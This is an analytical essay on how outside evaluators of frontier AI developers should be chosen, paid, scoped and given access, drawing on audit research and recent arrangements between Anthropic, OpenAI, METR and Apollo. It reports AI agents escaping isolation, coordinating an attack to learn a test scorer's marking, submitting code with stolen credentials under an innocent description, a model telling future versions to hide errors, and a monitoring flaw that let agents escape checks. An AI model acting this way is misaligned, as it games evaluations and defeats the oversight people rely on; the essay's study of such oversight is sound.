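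Duflo and colleagues expected central payment, random assignment and checks on the auditor's work to depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If auditors are assigned at random but nobody checks their work, they can take bribes or keep the fee and skip the measurements. An AI fund that paid evaluators but let developers choose them would leave the first of these loopholes open.

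Some of the design would be hard to copy in AI. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two AI evaluators may disagree about whether a result is a serious problem. That makes it difficult to pay evaluators for accuracy, although a second evaluator could still repeat some of the tests. Learning a developer's systems also takes much longer than learning a textile plant. When auditors need that long to learn a client's systems, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than one year at a time.

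### How much the method of choice matters

The formula for the value of a clean report shows why it matters how likely an evaluator is to report a problem it finds. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models have a serious problem (p = 0.2) and that three evaluators would each find it 80% of the time (d = 0.8), but differ in how likely they are to report it (r = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4).

If the developer picks the quietest evaluator, d × r is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The chance that a clean report hides a problem is then:

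0.2 × 0.68 / (0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8) = 0.136 / 0.936 = 14.5%

With a random draw, the average r is 0.67 and d × r is 0.53, so the risk falls to 10.4%.

| How the evaluator is chosen | d | Average r | Chance that a clean report hides a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer picks the quietest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 14.5% |
| Random draw among skilled evaluators | 0.8 | 0.67 | 10.4% |
| Random draw that ignores skill | 0.5 | 0.67 | 14.3% |
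| A well-informed regulator picks the frankest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.5% |

A draw loses nearly all its benefit if the pool includes unskilled evaluators. If d falls to 0.5, a clean report is worth about as little as one from the skilled evaluator who reports the fewest problems, and below 0.48 it is worth less. Whoever runs the process should therefore screen evaluators for skill before the draw.

A regulator that knew which evaluator was most frank would do better to choose that one than to pick at random, but this is hard to tell from outside. A random draw is useful because it doesn't require that knowledge.

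The example assumes that the developer knows which evaluators are quiet and wants a quiet one, which is the worst case for letting it choose. But the example also holds each evaluator's r fixed. In Gujarat, the same firms became more honest when plants could no longer choose them, so assigning evaluators by draw might help more than the example shows.

Using several evaluators could help even more. Suppose the developer must choose two and picks the two quietest, with r values of 0.7 and 0.4. If they work independently and both publish clean reports, the chance of a hidden problem is about 7%. Even if they always find the same problems, the chance is about 8%, still lower than with one evaluator drawn at random. Drawing both at random would reduce the chance to between 5% and 6%.

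The benefits of using several evaluators depend on each one deciding for itself what to report. Two evaluators that share donors and friends, or that both fear losing access, may both stay silent about the same finding. Two evaluations also need twice the staff. Anthropic nonetheless expects leading developers to work with several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

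### Who pays

Credit ratings offer some evidence on how much the source of payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Paying in advance solves only part of the problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with the rating agencies that companies would have to pay for ratings upfront. A company that has already paid can't withhold the fee over a bad rating, but it can hire a different agency next time.

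Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it proposed pooled or government funding in its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, explains that neither kind of funding existed when the deal was announced in September. In the meantime, Anthropic plans to try different evaluators under different funding arrangements, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports. That could be informative if the evaluators examine similar things and publish enough for outsiders to compare them. Direct payment is still a weakness, though, even when the developer is open about it.

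Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A partnership of this size would very likely count as "significant" business under the researchers' public letter.

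A limit on fees from one client would probably not prevent this conflict. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's payments are probably a small part of its revenue. But Accenture makes money by helping other companies adopt Claude, and a damaging report on Claude could hurt that business. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations, may have no role in selling Claude, but its parent company does.

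Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the Anthropic announcement, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on either developer, but it would have the same conflict of interest if it evaluated OpenAI.

METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it was discussing a trial of embedded evaluation that METR would fund. AFP reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

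Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. A fund would break the link between one developer's payment and one evaluator's report. But if the developers' industry body also ran the fund, they would still collectively control evaluators' income, and an evaluator who embarrassed one developer might fear losing funding from all of them.

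*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests nonprofit evaluators funded by companies, governments and donors. No evaluator would depend on a single funder, and companies would have no seats on its board. This would protect evaluators better than an industry-controlled fund, as long as the other funders gave enough for an evaluator to survive if the companies withdrew.

Brundage and colleagues see promise in having insurers pay for evaluations, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. Insurers therefore have good reason to want accurate evaluations, but only of the losses they cover. They have little financial reason to evaluate the risk of a disaster too large for them to pay for, or of harm to people who could never claim. Other options in the paper include payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work and an industry levy administered by an independent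 body.

The paper recommends none of these models because there is so little evidence, but it calls for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. The Gujarat results suggest that whoever controls the money in any fund should also assign the evaluators.

### Are there enough evaluators for strict rules?

The most practical objection to strict rules is that they would leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people on evaluating advanced AI. They estimated that METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Unless METR has grown a lot since then, the six people it has placed at Anthropic are a large part of its workforce. Many experts who could join an evaluator own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there.

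The field is also closely connected. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critique from inside the AI safety community, describes that community as a social cluster and names Apollo, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as its best-known evaluators. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, was OpenAI's policy chief before he founded AVERI, an organisation that wants to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Choosing an evaluator by lot from such organisations might still produce one with close social ties to the developer, and the evidence on auditors and executives from the same university suggests that such ties can matter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

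The shortage of people with the right skills is a good argument against long waiting periods and against excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer. It is a weak argument against the other rules, because banning payment that depends on results and not letting the developer choose the evaluator exclude nobody with those skills. Banning lead auditors from holding shares in the developer affects only a few people on each audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. Any such exception would need a published justification.

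Evaluators could also recruit from outside the AI field. Checking whether a company followed its own release procedure takes audit experience more than knowledge of AI, and many people at accounting and law firms have that experience. Security testing is also an established trade, although Brundage and colleagues warn that protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) raises problems that ordinary security audits don't cover. Using these firms for suitable work would free AI specialists for the rest.

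A draw also doesn't need a long list. The example above used three names, and even two would stop a developer from being sure of getting the evaluator it prefers. If only one qualified candidate has no serious conflict of interest, a draw is impossible and back-checks become the main protection. A second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, which would take far fewer staff than a second full evaluation.

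## Agreeing the scope and the access

A skilled evaluator with no conflict of interest can still write a worthless report by examining the wrong things. Before the work starts, the evaluator and the developer have to agree on the question the evaluation should answer and on what the evaluator may see.

### Writing the question first

The developer and the evaluator need to agree what question the evaluation should answer before they agree a list of access rights, because the list is hard to judge without knowing the question. For example, transcripts of a model's training are essential for finding out whether training rewarded deception, but almost useless for finding out whether staff respond to alarms. The developer can start by stating a safety claim. Both sides then agree what evidence would refute it, and work out what the evaluator has to see to look for that evidence. METR (2026) used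 a similar order in its July proposals for investigating incidents, going from the questions an investigation should answer to the access it might require.

The claim an evaluator is asked to test has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. "Safer" alone is too vague to check, but an evaluator can check whether the new model helps with fewer dangerous requests than the old one, and whether the requests in the test resemble real ones.

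The evidence also has to fit the claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. In an example from the paper, researchers might find less of a protein in treated cells and conclude that the treatment suppresses its production, but the cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a model that does nothing wrong in a test may be well behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

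Most safety claims also depend on assumptions that nobody has written down. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that regulators should make developers state and justify these assumptions. A developer might assume that it has thought of every important threat, that its test tasks are a fair substitute for real ones, or that its testers brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart thought many such assumptions couldn't yet be justified well. Writing them into the scope would at least show the evaluator where the developer's argument is weakest.

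### Apollo's four claims

In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator's job is to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. The idea builds on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo now wants outsiders to test that kind of argument. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, so the company seems comfortable with the general approach.

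"Scheming" covers many kinds of behaviour, so Apollo Research narrowed the question to whether a model ever tries to subvert the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. According to Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to make four claims confidently to continue safely. The table pairs each claim with an example of evidence against it and the access an evaluator would need.

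| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | What the evaluator has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training episodes that rewarded the model for evading oversight | Training transcripts, reward signals, training tasks and intermediate versions of the model |
| Strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards subversion | A realistic test in which the model tries to disable a monitor | Unreleased models, their reasoning text and enough computing power to run new tests |
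| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | One real attempt | Logs of internal use, monitoring records and incident reports |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | A planted case that the monitors miss | The monitors themselves and permission to attack them |

The third claim is easy to refute but very hard to confirm. Suppose an evaluator reads a random tenth of the logs and would recognise an attempt if it saw one. If the logs contained only one attempt, the evaluator would have a 10% chance of finding it, and even with ten separate attempts, it would miss them all about a third of the time.

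The fourth claim supports the second and third. If a model can hide its reasoning from the monitors, it may pass the tests and leave no obvious trace in the logs. A developer that leaves detection out of the scope therefore weakens any favourable findings on the other claims. The threat is realistic. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026 that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being checked, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

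A claim-based evaluation can miss problems that nobody thought to make a claim about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for embedded evaluators to investigate more widely so that they also find "unknown unknowns". The developer and evaluator could combine the two approaches by reserving perhaps a fifth of the evaluator's time for leads outside the agreed claims.

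### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

Psychologists sometimes settle the terms of a test with a colleague who expects the opposite result, which they call adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) did this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. After reading about a politically active woman, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that this error would disappear if researchers asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities and worded the question clearly. Kahneman disagreed. They agreed on the experiments in advance, with Mellers as arbiter, so neither could complain that the other had rigged the test, although Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently.

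Developers and evaluators both have reason to agree on a definition of "subversion" before the results are in, because neither side knows yet which definition will suit it. A developer that has accepted a definition will find it harder to argue later that a worrying episode doesn't count.

The arbiter may be even more useful in AI than in psychology. Hertwig or Kahneman could have run an experiment alone if the other had withdrawn, but an evaluator can't continue if the developer withdraws the model. An arbiter both sides trust could rule on what the agreed scope covers if they disagree halfway through the evaluation.

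### Why evaluators want to see training and internal use

Tests just before a launch often cover only a model's final checkpoint, the version the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late or too little. A model can do harm inside the company before its release, for example by sabotaging its successor. A deceptive model that recognises tests could pass them. And many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every internal use.

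A test of a finished model can miss problems that appeared during training, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026) evaluated the model from outside the company through an API. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, the raw reasoning text and updated answers to a questionnaire. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training the model began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with the training transcripts could have searched for those instructions. METR, with the access it had, could learn of them only if the finished model did something similar or OpenAI disclosed them.

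Apollo Research wants outside assessments of whole training runs to become standard. The evaluator would study intermediate checkpoints, training transcripts, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs.

Deep access also requires enough people to use it. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More access, staff and time would all have helped.

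Wider evaluations also tend to be less precise. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. An evaluator that tests a company's internal systems will need to repeat more of its tests to be as sure of each finding as it would be with a single model.

### Why developers hold things back

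Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that malicious actors could use some of the information relevant to its safety work, and that other parts, such as details of training, are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators, who can then publish their evidence and conclusions without revealing it.

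That solution depends on evaluators keeping the secrets, and some also work with competitors. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture (their internal design) for this reason, though the company says it will generally try to share these details when an assessment really needs them and its staff approve. Reuters reports that companies fear embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

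Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work on site will come across more sensitive information, sometimes by accident. They suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building and requiring a waiting period before they change jobs. OpenAI used some of these precautions in the summer test of its monitoring. It gave researchers from METR and Redwood devices that Reuters says never left the premises. These precautions are better than withholding information because the evaluator can still see the evidence.

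They don't resolve every conflict. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Architecture is one example. If a developer designed a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it out, monitors would have less text to read and Apollo's fourth claim would be much harder to support. An evaluator who couldn't see the design might not realise this.

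For such cases, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators receive whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. This is a sensible default because an evaluator can challenge a specific reason or suggest a safer way to see the material, whereas "commercially sensitive" could describe almost anything inside an AI company.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

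Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and have the weakest publication rights. Those in the second get more information, and those in the third, such as METR, have employee-like access. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review, so evaluators may be able to move to a higher tier.

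OpenAI negotiated a separate scope with each of its assessors. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the arrangements OpenAI announced in November 2026. It leaves out Goodfire, whose work is closer to collaboration.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Staff and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six people, since October 2026 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
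| Apollo at OpenAI | The four claims about subversion, in two stages | Six people for four months | At first, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One assessment agreed, with a broader one on monitoring still under discussion | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Nothing agreed beyond that run |
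| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, then about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and some researchers | Broader access only in the planned second assessment |

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses, is a reasonable place to look for subversion. In earlier joint work, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that as this training progresses, models can increasingly put what the grader wants ahead of users' instructions.

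On paper, the first stage of Apollo's assessment gives it the main access it needs to test the first claim. UA.News reports that Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see the reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

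OpenAI conceded in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that the scope was "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Within the chosen run, however, METR can set its own priorities and choose its experiments. OpenAI deserves some credit for the footnote, because it lets readers compare what METR wanted with what it received.

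Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests, so its result could be easy to misread. If it found the tests thorough, OpenAI's own results would be more believable, but a thorough test can still produce a bad result.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's first phase is strongest on alignment. Apollo's fourth claim and the second METR assessment include monitoring, but none of the assignments is mainly about what OpenAI's agents are permitted to do.

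### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, NPR reported. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's. thezvi objected that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a check that Anthropic gives as one purpose of embedded evaluation.

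Some of the strongest criticism comes from former OpenAI employees. Mikita Balesni, lead author of the 2024 safety case paper, later worked at OpenAI. In his last week there, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Both men knew the negotiations unusually well, but OpenAI had fired them, so they may hold a grievance.

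OpenAI says the access is deep. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurances, said it included "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company points out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also presented the agreements as a first phase, so on this view critics are judging a pilot as if it were the finished programme.

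The argument sharpened in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give initially. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still negotiating.

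Chen confirmed that the access covers a single run, the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI has done. The two sides agree on this but differ over whether that run is the whole assessment or the start of it. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether Apollo has reached a firm limit. A written scope for each stage, with a start date for the second stage, would have made this dispute much easier to settle.

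Even on Chen's account, the current access isn't employee-like in any ordinary sense. An employee studying subversion could presumably follow a suspicious pattern from one training run to another model, or to how colleagues were using it. Whether OpenAI has broken its promise depends on what it opens up next. The phrase "employee-like access" also caused some of the trouble, because employees of a large company don't all have the same access. Charnock and colleagues use a clearer standard: the access of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Anthropic likewise compares METR's access to that of its risk-assessment teams. Naming the job lets both sides check whether the evaluator has the same access as someone in that job.

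### How a narrow scope can mislead

Suppose Apollo examines the one run and finds no sign that it rewarded subversion. That finding could be correct even if another model had been tampering with its monitors during internal use. Brundage and colleagues call drawing a conclusion about a whole system or company from a part of it an abstraction error. A reader could easily make this error, especially if the developer's announcement left out the details.

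The formula for the value of a clean report can show the size of the problem. Let s be the share of serious problems that fall within the scope. The evaluator can find only those, so its overall discovery probability drops from d to s × d. The chance that a clean report hides a problem somewhere becomes:

p(1 − sdr) / [p(1 − sdr) + (1 − p)]

The table uses the evaluator from the earlier example who was close to the developer and free to report (d = 0.8, r = 0.95). One model in five has a serious problem, and no model has more than one. The numbers are again illustrative.

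| Share of problems within the scope (s) | Chance of a hidden problem in the part examined | Chance of a hidden problem anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 13.4% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 18.8% |

As the scope narrows, the evaluator's statement about the part it examined is more likely to be true, but the report gives less information about the model as a whole. In the last row, the evaluator could be 99.5% sure that there was no serious problem in that part, but the chance of a problem somewhere in the model would be almost 19%, compared with 20% before anyone looked. This happens even though nobody has lied or missed much and the evaluator's r has not fallen.

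The share of problems in scope, s, can differ from the share of the company's systems in scope. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is a small part of its work but may account for much of the risk. A developer could also choose a part it already knows to be sound, and s would then be close to zero. Evaluators should therefore ask why the developer chose that part and what it left out. An assessment limited to training would not have covered the Hugging Face breach itself, which happened during internal testing.

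A broad scope has a drawback too, because a small team has to spread its time. In this example, examining everything with a d of 0.4 gives a reader the same assurance as examining half the problems with a d of 0.8. If covering everything would push a team's d below 0.4, the team would do better to concentrate on half and say so.

A narrow scope may prevent Apollo from answering its question at all. Nightingale's researchers think the access limits could keep it from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That would be frustrating after four months of work. But the two sides can agree in advance that Apollo will report "could not assess" for any claim it couldn't test, which is more accurate than giving a clean result on a related claim.

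The scope also has to specify the date to which the assessment applies. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while the company was already expanding it. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which findings hold, and treating the findings as lapsed when those conditions change. For an assessment of one training run, an obvious condition is that the developer has not trained the model further.

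## Running the work: staff contact, confidentiality and time in post

A written scope lists the systems and documents an evaluator may see, but employees know a lot that isn't written down. An engineer may remember that a monitor failed for a week, or that a colleague's worry about a training run never appeared in the risk report. Whether the evaluator hears about such things depends on who may talk to whom and whether they feel safe doing so.

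### Who may talk to the evaluator

Anthropic restricts the subjects its employees may discuss with METR, while OpenAI restricts which employees may talk to its assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff can share information with METR's six embedded employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for the few categories the agreement reserves. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages them to do so.

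Apollo Research may speak only to OpenAI employees on a list chosen by the company, though UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to meet people who aren't on the list. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team in many cases.

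Letting staff approach the evaluator can reveal problems that interviews would miss. Suppose three of the 300 people who work on a model know about a serious problem that nobody has written down. An evaluator who interviews 15 of the 300 at random has about a 14% chance of meeting at least one of the three, and 60 interviews would raise that only to 49%. But if the three can approach the evaluator, and each has a one-in-three chance of doing so, the evaluator has about a 70% chance of hearing from at least one of them.

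The numbers are invented, and a helpful developer could do better than a random draw by listing the people who know most. An approved list works well for questions the developer has already thought of, but badly for problems that managers don't know about or would prefer not to discuss, which are the ones an evaluator most needs employees to raise. OpenAI's rule doesn't forbid employees from approaching Apollo, but an employee who knows the company will hear about it first may decide not to.

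The private interviews METR has asked for would make people more candid, but the evaluator would still have to know whom to invite. Internal chat would help, because it shows what employees are arguing about and who raised a concern first, but none of OpenAI's assessors can read it. The company has some reason for caution, since chat at any large company mixes safety discussions with personal matters and trade secrets. A search that the evaluator designs and a company employee runs might be a workable compromise.

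Conversations at OpenAI are also more useful as leads than as evidence. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee's remark can therefore raise d by helping Apollo work out which records to request, but it does little to raise r unless those records exist and Apollo can see them.

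### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach. Their investigation shows in unusual detail what outsiders can learn in a short stay. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them on contract.

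On 29 July 2026 they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem were out of scope.

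The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work on a hacking test.

The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI invited the team back for two more days in early August and another two in mid-August, because the team's first two drafts had raised questions about the data. These extra visits broadened the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the board, which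 brought the total to about 1,300.

The team then tested how complete the collection was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any evaluator working from records the developer has selected could run a similar check if it has a second set of records to compare them with.

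Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth, and Wijk and colleagues describe them as forthcoming. But good contact didn't make up for the lack of time. The team didn't learn until its third visit that it had mistaken an agent's name for the name of a stage in one of the agents' projects.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so AI agents did most of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free use and, by the last visit, let the team process text ten times as fast as at the start. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in the time available.

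Some of that analysis was wrong. One AI agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent under study had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the plan.

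The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have had less connection to the incident, though OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor's model read its transcripts. The investigators thought a human reader with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no human team could have read so much in six days. The report is strong evidence that the agents cooperated on a large scale, since that conclusion rests on thousands of messages. It is weaker evidence about how deceptive they were, because that depends more on the interpretation of each transcript.

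A footnote in the report also gives a rare first-hand account of pressure on r. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They write that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. But the pressure came from the hope of future invitations. Long familiarity can't have caused it, because three people felt it after only six days on site.

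### Three dismissals

About five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, METR's contact for the investigation; Balesni, who also worked on it for OpenAI; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

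Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody explained which communication was the problem or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

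Balesni gave a similar account. He said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that he denies sharing any. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had once given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

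On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and denied being the source of a press article about how hard OpenAI's newest model was to monitor.

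OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. After the letter appeared, the company said it had also found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. It denied any retaliation, saying it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that safety is debated there every day. Forlini writes that the company, in its comments to Fortune, did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

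OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. METR declined to comment. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's past behaviour, but acknowledges that a company can have good legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal. That behaviour is a reason to ask questions, but it can't establish what happened here.

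The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI announced new work with METR in November. Its scope was narrower than METR had proposed, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

The effect on the remaining staff may matter more. They have seen the main contact for an outside investigation lose his job, and have read his claim that nobody told him what he had done wrong. In the earlier example, the evaluator had a 70% chance of hearing about the problem when each of the three employees had a one-in-three chance of speaking up. If fear reduced each employee's chance to one in ten, the evaluator's chance would fall to 27%. This could happen even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals, because the staff can't see those reasons either.

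### What staff need in writing

The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". This is good advice whichever account is true. If the researchers mishandled information, a precise rule might have stopped them, and would at least have made the breach easier to explain to their colleagues. If they did nothing wrong, they could have cited the rule in their defence. OpenAI says its policies were already clear. If so, it would lose little by publishing the part that covers evaluators.

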